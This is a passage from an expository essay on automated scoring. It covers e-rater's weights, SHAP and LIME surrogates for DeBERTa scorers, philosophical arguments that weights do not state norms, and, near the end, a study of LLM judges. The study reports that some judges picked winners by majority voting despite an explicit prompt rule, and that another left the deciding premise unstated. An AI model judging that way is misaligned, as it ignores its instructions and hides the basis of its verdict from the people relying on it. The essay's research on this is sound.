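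The weight predicts exactly what the linear scorer does here, but it no longer predicts what a human rater would do, because the student has changed the phrases without changing the sources. ETS has separate programs that detect some anomalous essays and stop e-rater from scoring them. In 2006, Attali and Burstein knew of only one published study in which people had deliberately tried to fool e-rater, and they called for more.

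### Correlated features

Weights can also mislead when features overlap. Suppose the developers measure both the number of words and the number of sentences, and the two correlate at 0.95. A length-only formula gives them standardised weights of 0.6 and 0. An even-split formula gives them 0.3 and 0.3. For any essay, the two formulas differ by

0.3 × (words − sentences)

where both features are standardised. The variance of the difference between two standardised features is 2 × (1 − 0.95) = 0.1, so its standard deviation is about 0.316. Multiplying by 0.3 gives 0.095. The two formulas would therefore typically disagree by about a tenth of a point on a six-point scale, and after rounding most essays would get the same mark. Yet a reader of the length-only formula would conclude that the number of sentences is irrelevant, while a reader of the even-split formula would conclude that it counts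 as much as length. Weights of 0.9 and −0.3 are just as close to the length-only formula, and they would suggest that raters dislike sentences.

Small chance differences in the human marks can determine which of these formulas a regression produces. A correlation of 0.95 between two features makes each weight about 3.2 times as uncertain as it would be if the features were unrelated (the factor is 1/√(1 − 0.95²)). Developers would need roughly ten times as many essays to estimate the weights with the same precision as for unrelated features.

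Attali and Burstein report that such reversals are common, with a feature raising scores in one fitted model and lowering them in another. They suggest limiting the statistical weights, partly to avoid positive or negative signs that users would find hard to accept. They also averaged the weights from ten groups of essays, covering seven school grades, two kinds of GMAT essay and the TOEFL, and applied the averages to every group. These scores agreed with human raters about as well as scores from weights fitted to each group. This is reassuring for anyone who wants one consistent standard, but it also makes agreement with raters weak evidence for any particular set of weights.

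The weights still accurately describe the program that uses them. A program with the length-only formula doesn't use the number of sentences, which matters when someone acts on the explanation. If a student splits long sentences in two, raising the number of sentences by one standard deviation while keeping the length the same, the score rises by 0.3 under the even-split formula and stays the same under the length-only one. However, neither set of weights measures what the raters valued.

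### Statistical weights and experts' weights

If statistics cannot settle the weights, experts in writing could set them instead. Ben-Simon and Bennett (2007), in *Toward More Substantively Meaningful Automated Essay Scoring*, tested this with e-rater on essays by 1,255 eighth-grade students from the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a US survey of school achievement. Each student wrote an informative and a persuasive essay. Two committees, each with five teachers, officials and academics, divided 100 points among the five dimensions that e-rater's features represent. They did so once before they learned how e-rater measures the dimensions and again afterwards. Before its final decision, Committee 1 also saw the statistical weights, while Committee 2 did not. For the informative essay, the average weights were:

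| Dimension | Statistical | Committee 1, initial | Committee 1, final | Committee 2, initial | Committee 2, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar, usage, mechanics and style | 43% | 13% | 25% | 16% | 23% |
| Organisation and development | 14% | 37% | 24% | 36% | 29% |
| Topical vocabulary | 6% | 28% | 19% | 35% | 40% |
| Word complexity | 8% | 11% | 13% | 9% | 6% |
| Length | 30% | 11% | 19% | 4% | 2% |

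The committees' initial weights were much closer to each other than to the statistical ones. Both committees weighted organisation and topical vocabulary far above errors and length, the reverse of the statistical weights. However, ETS had chosen the 30% for length by judgment rather than statistical estimation, as a common default to keep length from dominating the scores.

Ben-Simon and Bennett suspect that errors carry a heavy statistical weight because raters have to work fast and agree with each other, and errors are quick to spot and hard to dispute. If so, the 43% measures how people marked under pressure rather than how important they thought grammar was.

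The experts' final weights also mix their values with their judgments of how e-rater measured each feature. Once the committees saw how it measured organisation, they gave organisation less weight. They objected that the program recognised only the five-paragraph essay and that harder words are not necessarily better. Some members raised the weights of features they found tolerable to reduce the influence of features they found worse. Members also disagreed more than the averages show. In Committee 2, individual weights for organisation ranged from 0 to 50.

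The scores from Committee 1's weights correlated with the average of two human ratings about as closely as the statistical scores did (0.74 against 0.73 on the informative essay, and 0.75 for both on the persuasive one). Committee 2's weights did somewhat worse, at 0.67 and 0.70. Even Committee 1's scores matched human marks exactly less often than the statistical scores did, by 3 to 7 percentage points. A testing programme could reasonably accept that loss for weights that writing experts find easier to defend.

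However, the weight given to length in the formula is a poor guide to how much longer essays benefit. Committee 1 cut it from 30% to 19%, but on the informative essay the correlation between scores and length rose from 0.81 to 0.87. The committee had given more weight to the organisation and development features, which are the number of parts in the argument and the average number of words in each part. Their product is close to the total number of words, so the extra weight brought length back in. Committee 2 reduced the weight for length to 2%, but its scores still correlated with length at 0.73, compared with 0.57 for a human rater.

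Better weights also cannot correct a poor measurement. For each essay question, Ben-Simon and Bennett gave each committee 60 responses whose human score differed sharply from the score produced by the committee's own weights, without saying which score was which. In three of the four sets, the experts' verdicts were significantly closer to the human scores than to any automated ones. The experts mostly cited content and organisation, which they had tried to weight more heavily. Some of the essays merely restated the question, and e-rater had scored these higher than the human rater had. The researchers selected responses with large score differences, so the results illustrate how the program fails but don't measure how often it does.

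### Surrogate models

Fine-tuned text models and LLM judges have no list of named weights to inspect. *Validity Arguments for Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2024) orders scoring methods from most to least transparent, starting with regression on hand-built features and ending with prompting a large language model. For the less transparent methods, researchers who want weights have to get them from a surrogate model.

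*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, a method that builds a surrogate around a single case. To explain an opaque scorer's mark for the uniforms essay, a researcher would make several thousand copies of the essay, delete a random selection of words from each, and have the scorer mark every copy. The researcher would then fit a linear formula that predicts the marks from which words are present or absent. Copies closer to the original count for more in the fitting, and limiting the formula to, say, ten words keeps it readable. Its weights describe how the scorer behaves near this essay, and they may be wrong for other essays, where the same words may not matter.

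This can expose serious faults. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a program that classified online messages as being about Christianity or atheism. It was right 94% of the time, but LIME showed that it relied on header words such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. As with asthma in the pneumonia model, the readers recognised the fault because they already knew the word had nothing to do with the subject.

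A surrogate can explain a model's decision only in terms of the surrogate's own features. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia photographs "retro". A list of the patches present in the picture could not explain that label. Similarly, a formula built from single words could not show that a scorer marked the uniforms essay down because one school's results do not support a general claim.

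### How SHAP divides up a score

In a linear formula with unrelated features, each feature's contribution is simple to calculate. In other models, the effect of one feature may depend on the others. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proposed SHAP, which calculates contributions by adapting a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together.

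The method starts from the model's average score, which is the best guess at an essay's score before any of its features are known. It then reveals the essay's features one at a time and records how much each changes the expected score. Because a feature's effect can depend on the order, the method repeats this for every possible order and averages each feature's changes.

Suppose an opaque scorer uses only length and evidence phrases, and its average score is 3.5. The expected score for the uniforms essay is 3.7 given only its length, and 3.3 given only its shortage of evidence phrases. Given both, the score is 3.0, because this scorer gives especially low scores to long essays with few evidence phrases.

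| Order | Change for length | Change for evidence phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Length, then evidence phrases | +0.2 | −0.7 |
| Evidence phrases, then length | −0.3 | −0.2 |
| Average (the SHAP values) | −0.05 | −0.45 |

The SHAP values sum to −0.5, the whole difference between 3.5 and 3.0. The −0.05 for length combines two larger effects that nearly cancel. Length raises an essay's score when its evidence is unknown and lowers it when the essay has little evidence. Someone who read only the SHAP values would think that length hardly mattered.

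For M features, the SHAP value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [f(S and i) − f(S)]

where the sum runs over every group S of the other features, |S| is the number of features in the group, and f(S) is the expected score when only the features in S are known. With 61 features there are more than a quintillion such groups, so software uses approximations or shortcuts for particular kinds of model. For a linear model with independent features, Lundberg and Lee show that the formula reduces to the weight multiplied by the distance from the average. The SHAP values for the linear scorer, if its features were independent, are therefore the contributions already given for the uniforms essay: +0.3, −0.6 and −0.2.

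Lundberg and Lee also prove that this is the only way to divide a prediction into a sum of contributions that meets three conditions. The contributions must add up to the prediction, a missing feature must contribute zero, and a feature's contribution must not fall if the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much to every combination of the other features. These are sensible rules for dividing up a score, but the contributions can meet them even if the scorer gives bad writing high scores.

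Correlated features cause trouble here too, because the "expected score" can be calculated in two ways. Suppose an essay is one standard deviation above average in both words and sentences, and the formula gives words a weight of 0.6 and sentences a weight of 0. If the calculation treats the features as independent, words get the full 0.6 and sentences get nothing. If it accounts for their correlation of 0.95, words get 0.315 and sentences get 0.285, even though the formula ignores sentences, because the number of sentences helps predict the number of words. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP in the second way, but several of their practical methods assume independence. A reader needs to know which version produced a chart of SHAP values before concluding that a model uses a feature.

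### Six DeBERTa scorers and their surrogates

Hemenway and Wolfe (2026), in *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models*, combined a surrogate with SHAP to explain essay scores from DeBERTa. They used three writing prompts for grades 6 and 8, with roughly 12,700 responses to each. Human raters had scored every response for Expression and for Conventions (grammar, mechanics and usage). The researchers trained six models, one for each trait on each prompt, and the models agreed well with the human scores, with quadratic weighted kappas between about 0.78 and 0.89. These were research models that never produced scores for students' reports.

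They then measured 61 features of every response and tried to reproduce DeBERTa's scores, rather than the human ones, from those features. Before interpreting any weights, they compared four methods by R², the share of the variation in DeBERTa's scores that a method reproduces.

| Method | How it uses the 61 features | R² across the six models |
|---|---|---|
| Theory-driven | Averages them in six groups chosen in advance, then fits a linear regression | 0.33–0.57 |
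| Hierarchical | Averages them in clusters of correlated features, then fits a linear regression | 0.26–0.55 |
| Factor analysis | Reduces them to at most eight underlying factors, then fits a linear regression | 0.43–0.86 |
| Random forest | Averages 100 decision trees built on the individual features | 0.81–0.95 |

If DeBERTa's scores had a standard deviation of one point, the typical error would be about 0.2 points at an R² of 0.95 and about 0.8 points at an R² of 0.33. The theory-driven groups, with names such as "Cohesion" and "Syntactic Complexity", would have been the easiest to present to teachers, but they would have described a formula that often disagreed with DeBERTa.

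The researchers tested the random forest on the 20% of responses that they had kept out of its training, but tested the other methods on the same responses they had used to fit them. This favours the methods that did worse, so it doesn't undermine the ranking, but the exact gaps mean little. The forest's success also doesn't prove that DeBERTa combines features in complicated ways, because the other three methods all condensed the features first and, as Hemenway and Wolfe note, may have lost information in doing so. An ordinary regression on all 61 features would have helped to settle this, but the researchers didn't include one.

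They next calculated SHAP values for the forests, using a version that breaks the correlations between features, and ranked the features by the average size of their contributions. "Cohesion strength" came first in all six models, and "response completeness" was consistently near the top. Within each prompt, the models for Expression and Conventions shared 15 to 18 of their 20 leading features. The main difference was that vocabulary features counted for more in Expression, while clause length, readability and control of sentence structure counted for more in Conventions.

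The names of these features can suggest more than the features measure. "Response completeness" rises with the number of sentences, up to five. "Cohesion strength" combines word overlap between neighbouring sentences with the number of sentences, so its importance may come largely from length. "Analytical sophistication" combines long or academic words with complex syntax, and does not assess any analysis. Many of the 61 features are composites of others on the list, so SHAP has to divide credit among several versions of the same information. A composite can rank highly even if DeBERTa computes nothing like it. The rankings also use the absolute size of each contribution, so they do not show whether a feature raises or lowers the score.

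Finally, Hemenway and Wolfe asked how well the leading features matched the scoring rubrics. One researcher listed the features that seemed to represent each part of each rubric. For the 15 leading features in each model, they then calculated the share of total importance that belonged to features on the list for that trait. This share was 90% to 95% for Expression and 12% to 18% for Conventions.

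The gap is surprisingly large, given that the two traits share most of their leading features. Much of it probably comes from the lists. Cohesion strength counts as a match for Expression, whose rubric covers organisation, but as a mismatch when it is prominent in a Conventions model. The high figure for Expression is also less impressive than it looks, because the researchers designed several composite features with the rubrics in mind. No one independently checked the lists, and Hemenway and Wolfe present the percentages as descriptions that depend on the lists, not as measures of validity.

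They offer three explanations for the low figure. The Conventions models may respond to general signs of a good essay, much as PEG predicted creativity from word lengths and commas. The 61 features may measure grammar too crudely, since the grammar check detects only certain errors of subject–verb agreement. Or the list for Conventions may omit features that belong on it. Their data cannot distinguish between these explanations, and they recommend better measures of grammar, spelling and punctuation. A more direct test would be to correct the errors in a sample of responses, change nothing else, and have DeBERTa score them again. If the Conventions scores barely changed, the problem would lie in the models, regardless of how good the features and lists were.

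## Why a set of weights does not state a norm

If a linear scorer predicts teachers' marks well, it is natural to read its weights as a summary of what the teachers value. Some of the trouble with this reading is practical, since features are often poor proxies and overlapping features make weights unstable. But suppose the developers could measure the evidence in an essay directly and had enough essays to estimate every weight exactly. The weights still wouldn't show which norm the teachers follow, for these reasons:

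1. A norm specifies what counts for or against a piece of work, the conditions under which it counts, and what prevails in a conflict.
2. An estimated weight is an average. It is the difference in score that goes with a feature across a population of essays when the other features stay the same.
3. Different norms can produce the same weights.
4. One norm can produce different weights in different populations.

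A reader therefore cannot work back from the weights to the norm.

### Evidence that counts only if it is relevant

Suppose a teacher marks essays on the claim that uniforms improve school results, and follows the norm that evidence earns credit only if it is relevant to the claim. An essay that cites evidence and keeps to the claim gets a 4, and every other essay gets a 2. Citing two studies of what uniforms cost parents earns no credit, because they are not relevant to school results.

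A developer records whether each essay cites evidence and whether it keeps to the claim, and fits an additive formula to a batch with equal numbers of all four kinds of essay. The best fit is

score = 1.5 + 1 × evidence + 1 × relevance

where each feature is 1 if the essay has it and 0 if it does not. Now suppose a second teacher thinks one merit is enough, and gives a 3 to any essay with evidence or relevance and a 1 to an essay with neither.

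| Essay | First teacher: evidence counts only if relevant | Second teacher: one merit is enough | Best additive formula for either teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Evidence only | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Relevance only | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Both | 4 | 3 | 3.5 |

The two teachers disagree about every kind of essay, but the same formula fits both best, with an R² of 0.67 for each. The formula adds a full point for irrelevant evidence, which is more than the first teacher gives and less than the second does.

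The weights also depend on which essays a teacher receives. Suppose the first teacher marks three more batches by the same norm. Half the essays in each batch cite evidence, and these are as likely as the others to keep to the claim. Evidence adds two points to an essay that keeps to the claim and nothing to one that doesn't, so its weight in each batch is twice the share of essays that keep to the claim.

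| Share of essays that keep to the claim | Weight for evidence | Weight for relevance | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.53 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.67 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 1.0 | 0.91 |

The formula fits best in the batch where it is most wrong about irrelevant evidence. In that batch it adds 1.8 points for such evidence, but only 5% of the essays contain any, so the error hardly lowers R².

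A developer who suspected that the first teacher rewards evidence only when it is relevant could add a product of the two features. The formula score = 2 + 2 × evidence × relevance matches that teacher's marks exactly. But the developer has to think of this product, and ten yes-or-no criteria allow 1,013 different products of two or more. The batch must also include essays that would score differently under each norm. If no essay in the batch cites irrelevant evidence, an additive formula fits the first teacher's marks perfectly, but it predicts a 4 for the first essay that does, which the teacher would give a 2.

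SHAP has the same problem because it also averages over other essays. Suppose a program follows the first teacher's norm exactly, and an essay in the evenly mixed batch has irrelevant evidence. The essay gets a 2, and the batch average is 2.5. The SHAP values are +0.25 for the evidence and −0.75 for the lack of relevance, although the essay would still get a 2 without the evidence.

### Whether reasons add up

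Moral philosophers have a similar dispute about whether value is additive. *The Significance of Value Additivity* defines value as additive if a whole is always worth exactly the sum of what its parts are worth. G. E. Moore warned against assuming this in 1903, and counterexamples are easy to find. A football team of mediocre players who coordinate well may beat a team of brilliant players who don't.

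Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, used the point to criticize a common way of arguing in ethics. To find out whether a factor matters morally, a philosopher imagines two cases that differ only in that factor and asks whether the verdict changes. Kagan objected that the result from one pair of cases applies to others only if the factor makes the same contribution whatever else is true.

The first teacher gives two essays about the cost of uniforms a 2 each, although one has studies and the other doesn't, which suggests that evidence doesn't matter to this teacher. Of two essays that keep to the claim, the one with studies gets a 4 and the one without gets a 2, which suggests that evidence is worth two points. Neither conclusion holds in general. Regression in effect averages many such comparisons, and in the evenly mixed batch the average is one point, although no such pair differs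 by that amount.

The philosopher Jonathan Dancy defends a more radical view, holism about reasons, on which a reason in favour of something in one case may be no reason, or even a reason against it, in another. If an object looks red, that is normally a reason to believe it is red, but for someone who has taken a drug that makes blue things look red, it is a reason to believe the object is blue. Similarly, a personal anecdote may strengthen a speech but weaken a laboratory report, in which case a single weight for anecdotes would be wrong for at least one of them.

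*Essentially Comparative Concepts* (Dancy, 2005) discusses Larry Temkin's related idea that the factors relevant to comparing two alternatives may vary with the alternatives. Such variation would be hard to capture with an ordinary reward model, which gives each answer one score to be used in every comparison.

Schwarz defends additivity in *Is value additive?*, arguing that we can find out how good something is overall just by adding up how good each of its features is, while admitting that the view seems unpopular in both ethics and economics. The first teacher's norm can be written additively. If the developer replaces the two features with a single one, "relevant evidence", worth two points, the marks become a simple sum. But the condition is then part of the feature's definition, so a reader learns the norm from the words "relevant evidence", and the weight of 2 adds only how much such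 evidence is worth.

### Why weighted sums predict experts so well

Decades of psychological research show that simple weighted sums predict experts' judgments remarkably well, even when the experts insist that they look for patterns. This seems to count against the argument that a set of weights does not state a norm.

Lewis Goldberg's *Man versus Model of Man* (1970) used the judgments of 29 clinical psychologists, who had each read the personality-test profiles of 861 psychiatric patients and rated how likely each patient was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. Goldberg fitted a weighted sum of the test's 11 scale scores to each psychologist's ratings, leaving out the complicated patterns across scales that clinical lore considered decisive. For 86% of the psychologists, the formula agreed better with the patients' actual diagnoses than the psychologist did. The gain was small, from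 an average correlation of 0.28 to one of 0.31. Goldberg attributed it to the formula's consistency, since people get tired, bored or distracted.

This is good evidence that the formulas are useful, but weak evidence about how the psychologists reasoned. The typical formula correlated at 0.77 with the ratings of the psychologist it modeled, so it accounted for about 59% of the variation in those ratings. The rest was only partly error, since the psychologists' departures from their formulas had a slight positive correlation (0.08) with the part of the diagnoses that a weighted sum of the scales could not predict. Goldberg thought such formulas were probably somewhat inappropriate for explaining how clinicians combine information.

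An experiment by Yntema and Torgerson, which Goldberg describes, gives stronger evidence because the experimenters knew the true rule. They trained people to judge objects by size, shape and colour, using a rule in which the effect of one property depended on the others. After training, the correlation with the correct answers was 0.84 for one person's judgments and 0.89 for a weighted sum fitted to those judgments. The weighted sum was more accurate than the person who had learned the rule, even though it had the wrong form, so accurate predictions from a weighted sum cannot show that a rule is additive.

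Predictive accuracy cannot single out one set of weights. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes predictions of how well 111 psychology students would do in graduate school, based on a test score, their college grades and the selectivity of their college. Weights estimated by regression gave predictions that correlated at 0.38 with later faculty ratings when tested on students outside the fitting sample. Equal weights did better, at 0.48. An earlier report, *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (Dawes, 1972), found that even models with random weights could outperform real judges. If so many sets of weights predict well, the success of any one set is weak evidence of what the judges, or the subject itself, require.

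Dawes's explanation is that people are good at choosing what to look at but poor at combining it. In one study, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, coded what they saw, and rated the overall severity. Their severity ratings did not predict how long the patients survived, but a regression on the features they had coded did. Dawes adds that weighted sums work when experts have coded each feature so that a higher value predicts a higher outcome, whatever the values of the other features. The experts have therefore put much of their knowledge into the formula before anyone estimates a weight, as a developer does by coding "relevant evidence" instead of "evidence".

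Dawes also found that a couple's rate of lovemaking minus their rate of arguing predicts how happy they say they are, with a correlation of 0.40 in one group of 27. Few people would take the weights in this formula, +1 and −1, as a statement of what makes a marriage good.

Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, had already called such formulas "paramorphic", a term from mineralogy. Calcite is a paramorph of aragonite; both have the formula CaCO₃, but their crystals have different structures. The chemical formula explains many of a mineral's properties without revealing its structure, and Hoffman thought a formula for a judge's ratings was incomplete in the same way. Even a formula that predicted every rating perfectly would not reveal the judge's mental process. For two positive quantities, X + Y always equals √(X² + 2XY + Y²), so no set of ratings could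 show which of the two a judge had calculated.

Hoffman also reports a case that counts against relying on experts' own accounts. In interviews for a 1957 study by H. T. Martin, one psychologist described an elaborate method of rating people's sociability, in which some test scales counted only if both members of a pair were very high or very low. A formula built to match this description predicted the psychologist's ratings slightly worse than a plain weighted sum did (correlations of 0.88 and 0.91). Hoffman wondered whether people like to think of themselves as more complex than they are. That may be right, but the formula was only one way of translating the description into mathematics, and Hoffman acknowledged that this was a sample of one. An expert's stated norm may therefore describe the expert's habits poorly. But the habits don't determine the norm either. If teachers' marks rise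 with neat handwriting, it does not follow that handwriting ought to count.

### Learning evaluators' preferences without assuming weights

Instead of using weights, developers could estimate the whole relationship between criteria and overall scores. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (Kitch and Shah, 2026) does this for evaluators who score several criteria and then give an overall score. It assumes only that raising the score on one criterion, with the others unchanged, never lowers the overall score. This allows thresholds, vetoes and conditions such as the first teacher's.

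The paper first proves that for some relationships of this kind, even the best weighted sum has an error of the same order as random guessing. The same is true of more flexible formulas that apply a nonlinear scale to each criterion and multiply criteria together. This is a worst case, and the proof does not show that it is common.

Kitch and Shah also show that the usual practice of comparing weights to find out which criterion matters more can mislead when some combinations of criterion scores are more common than others. Regression can then rank two criteria in the wrong order, or rank one above the other when the evaluators treat them identically, even if the scores contain no random error. For example, the first teacher's norm is symmetrical, because an essay with only evidence and an essay with only relevance both get a 2. Yet in the batch where 90% of essays keep to the claim, evidence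 has a weight of 1.8 and relevance 1.0. Kitch and Shah point to a published study that used such weights to conclude that specialists in one field care more about novelty than people with expertise in two. They show that the opposite could be true, but do not claim that it is.

Their own method chooses a function f that keeps the following quantity as small as possible:

(average squared error of f) + λ × (average squared distance between f and the nearest weighted sum)

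If λ is zero, f can be any function that never decreases as a criterion score rises, and if λ is infinite, f must be a weighted sum. The method tries twenty values of λ and keeps the one that gives the best predictions on evaluations left out of the fitting.

Kitch and Shah prove two guarantees, assuming independent random noise. If the evaluators use a weighted sum, the method's error is at most a modest multiple of what ordinary regression would achieve. If they use anything else that fits the assumption, the error still shrinks towards zero as the data grow, as long as every combination of criterion scores has some chance of occurring. The bound on this error shrinks slowly, roughly in proportion to N^(−1/d) for N evaluations and d criteria, so with six criteria it takes about 64 times as many evaluations to halve the bound.

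They tested the method on 332,349 hotel reviews from Tripadvisor, in which travellers had rated six aspects of a stay and the stay as a whole from one to five stars. Compared with regression, it reduced the average squared error of prediction from 0.245 to 0.217, or by 12%. Most of the remaining error arose because travellers who gave the same six ratings gave different overall ratings. Even the best possible function for the test reviews therefore had an error of 0.204, or a typical miss of about 0.45 stars. The method removed 69% of regression's avoidable error, meaning the error above 0.204. A weighted sum was thus nearly good enough for predicting ratings, but much worse for describing what travellers valued. With the other aspects at three stars, raising service from one star to two made a large difference to the overall rating, while raising it from four to five made almost none.

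Peer review scores depart more clearly from a weighted sum. Kitch and Shah analysed 75,859 reviews for the 2026 edition of ICLR, a large AI conference whose reviewers score a paper's soundness, presentation and contribution from 1 to 4 and its overall merit from 0 to 10. An extra point on one criterion raised the overall rating by about 0.4 when the other criteria had scores of 1 or 2, and by about 1.2 when they had scores of 3 or 4. On reviews left out of the fitting, the weighted sum performed worst of the models they tried.

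This curve is closer to a norm than a list of weights is, because it shows that one merit counts for more when a paper has others, but it does not show why. Reviewers may think that a contribution is worth little unless the paper's methods are sound, or they may simply avoid giving top scores until a paper has impressed them in every way. Either would produce the same curve, but only the first is a standard that an author could argue with. The curve also does not describe any particular reviewer. Under a simplified model of acceptance, Kitch and Shah estimate that nearly 16% of decisions would change if every reviewer combined the criteria the way their function does.

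### Weights that someone lays down

A different reply is that some weights are part of the scoring rules rather than estimates. If an exam board announces that evidence counts for 40% of the mark, organisation for 40% and grammar for 20%, its examiners must follow those weights. The experts' weights for e-rater would also have been rules if ETS had adopted them.

Such weights do state part of a norm. They set the trade-offs between criteria, so a student who loses a point on organisation can make it up with a point on evidence or two on grammar. They also commit the board to the view that a student can make up for any fault elsewhere. If the board thinks an essay with invented sources should fail however well it reads, it needs a separate rule.

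A set of weights does not specify what the criteria mean. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of how much depends on their meaning. Pan, Xia and colleagues used MultiPref, a dataset in which four people compare the same two AI answers on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and then say which they prefer overall. They predicted each person's preference with a strict rule, under which an answer wins only if it is better on at least one criterion and worse on none. When an answer wins under this rule, any set of positive weights would pick it too.

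When the researchers applied the rule to a person's own judgments on the three criteria, it contradicted that person's overall preference in 0.6% of 2,707 comparisons. When they used the average judgments of the other three people instead, it contradicted that preference 28.8% of the time. Different weights cannot explain this gap. Some of it may arise because people who have already chosen a favourite rate it higher on each criterion. But much of it probably reflects real disagreement about which answer was more helpful or truthful, which agreeing on the weights would not have resolved.

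Weights also don't explain why a criterion should count. Kagan (1992), in *The Structure of Normative Ethics*, criticizes textbooks for presenting utilitarianism, contractarianism and virtue theory as rival answers to the same questions, when they address different ones. One question is which factors determine whether an act is right, and another is why those factors matter. The exam board's 40% relates to the first question. A teacher who wanted to know whether a persuasive speech needs as much evidence as a research essay would have to ask why the board wanted evidence.

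### Rubrics that leave the trade-off open

Many rubrics list criteria without weights or priorities, and their wording does not determine which answer is better either. Pan and colleagues give the example of two answers to the question "How can I get to campus?" Answer A suggests walking or taking the bus and mentions the cost, while answer B briefly recommends one option.

| Criterion | A | B | One set of weights | Another set of weights |
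|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names two travel options | pass | fail | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Mentions travel cost | pass | fail | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Selects one option | fail | pass | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Uses at most 12 words | fail | pass | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Winner | | | A, by 0.70 to 0.30 | B, by 0.70 to 0.30 |

Both sets of weights are compatible with the rubric. Pan and colleagues therefore count a verdict as supported only if every permissible set of weights favours the same answer. If a judge picks a winner when this condition isn't met, without declaring the extra premise it needs, they call this "silent value completion". The term describes only the judge's output, not its intentions or internal reasoning.

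The TradeoffBench test measures how often this happens. It consists of 4,200 pairs of answers to simple problems, such as which of 66 and 11 is larger, with five pass-or-fail criteria: correctness, completeness, format, brevity and the use of a required word. The criteria conflict in 1,345 of the pairs, meaning that each answer is better on at least one criterion. In the main experiment, the judge saw only which answer was better on each criterion, not the answers themselves. This was meant to separate errors in applying the rule from errors in reading the answers. The prompt gave the strict rule, told the judge to return "underdetermined" for every conflict, and prohibited weights, priorities and majority voting.

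Six open-weight models with no reasoning step applied the rule perfectly when there was no conflict. Yet they picked a winner in between 9% (Mistral-Small-24B) and 81% (GLM-4-9B) of the conflicts. Many of these choices depended on the order of the answers. GLM-4-9B, for example, often picked the first answer in both orders. In 577 cases a model chose the same answer in both orders, and that answer always won on more criteria. The models had followed majority voting, which the prompt had ruled out. The 577 cases are not independent, because they include repeats of the same pair with different models.

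Reasoning almost eliminated these violations. Three models were tested with reasoning switched on, using every possible combination of results on five criteria. They broke the rule in 2 of 9,720 judgments of conflicts and made no mistakes on the pairs without a conflict.

In practice, however, an explicit rule is unusual, and reasoning cannot supply a trade-off that the rubric omits. Pan and colleagues gave GPT-6.1-sol, a recent OpenAI model, the full text of the answers for 200 conflicts, each in both orders. With the explicit rule, it correctly declined to choose all 400 times. Without any rule for trade-offs, it could still answer "underdetermined" and explain why, but it picked a winner 176 times. Its own comparison of the criteria showed a conflict in all 176 cases, and in 119 of them (29.8% of the 400) it never stated the premise that decided its choice. The researchers changed the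 required output format along with the instruction, so the difference between the two conditions may not be due to the rule alone.

When GPT-6.1-sol did state a premise, the premise was most often that one answer won on more criteria. The model picked a winner in 5% of conflicts with one criterion on each side, and in 96% of those with four against one. If the one is correctness, a wrong answer can win by being complete, well formatted and brief. A critique may list each answer's merits accurately and still leave out the only premise that the losing side would want to dispute.

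A judge can also remove a conflict between criteria by scoring them differently. Pan and colleagues tested models on 23 MultiPref pairs for which all four people agreed that each answer was better in some respect. Under the explicit rule, GPT-6.1-sol still picked a winner in 16 of 45 valid judgments, and Qwen3.8-27B in 35 of 46. These verdicts all followed the rule, because the models had judged one answer at least as good on every criterion. Someone who checked only whether the verdicts matched the models' criterion scores would find nothing wrong.

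Pan and colleagues recommend that evaluators leave such conflicts undecided or declare the premise that settles them. They tried the second option on HUMAINE, a dataset in which people compared AI models on four criteria and overall. The strict rule decided 78.0% of the 30,425 comparisons set aside for evaluation. Requiring each criterion to have a weight between 20% and 40% raised this to 80.5%, because three criteria could then outweigh one. Where people had a clear overall preference, the verdicts in the newly decided cases contradicted it 3.9% of the time, compared with 0.9% for the strict rule's verdicts. Declaring a premise lets people see what decided the case, but they may not agree with the premise.

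The researchers also tried to infer permissible weights for 80 MultiPref raters, using up to four earlier choices each rater had made between answers with conflicting merits. For two of the raters, no set of weights fit even these few choices. Those two may have chosen carelessly or followed a norm that weights cannot express.

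## Written critiques: naming a fault and grounding it

Unlike a set of weights, a written critique can state a norm and explain why it applies, but many critiques do neither. For example, "The evidence is thin" names a fault in the uniforms essay without pointing to a passage or a norm.

### The three links of a grounded criticism

A fully grounded criticism is linked to a place in the work, a norm, and the reason the norm applies in this case. The table adds these links to the judge's remark one at a time, and each of its four versions includes the text of the rows above it.

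| Link added | Text added |
|---|---|
| None | The evidence is thin. |
| Place in the work | The only support for the main claim is one school where exam results rose in the year after it introduced uniforms. |
| Norm | A claim about effects needs evidence against rival explanations. |
| Reason the norm applies | The essay claims that uniforms caused the rise, but a new head teacher or an easier exam could have caused it too. |

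The student can check or dispute each link. If the essay also discussed a second school, the student could point to the paragraph that the judge overlooked. The student could also question the norm, or answer the last sentence by pointing out that the school had the same head teacher in both years.

Some faults cannot be traced to a single passage. The criticism that the essay never mentions a school without uniforms, for example, is true only if no such school appears anywhere in it, so one overlooked mention makes the criticism false.

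A critique can also cite a norm that doesn't apply:

> The essay's central claim rests on results from a single school. Sound empirical work reports its sample size and tests its findings for statistical significance. The essay does neither, which seriously weakens its conclusion.

This sounds more expert than the grounded version. It describes the essay correctly and cites a real norm, but one meant for researchers reporting their own data rather than for a student citing a school's results. Following the advice would not fix the essay either. A significance test might show that the rise was too large to be chance, but not that uniforms caused it rather than the new head teacher. A student who doesn't know what significance tests are for would struggle to see the mistake.

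### How an LLM judge produces a critique

A language model writes one token at a time, each depending on the prompt and the tokens already written. The norms in an LLM judge's critique may come from criteria in its prompt or from its training.

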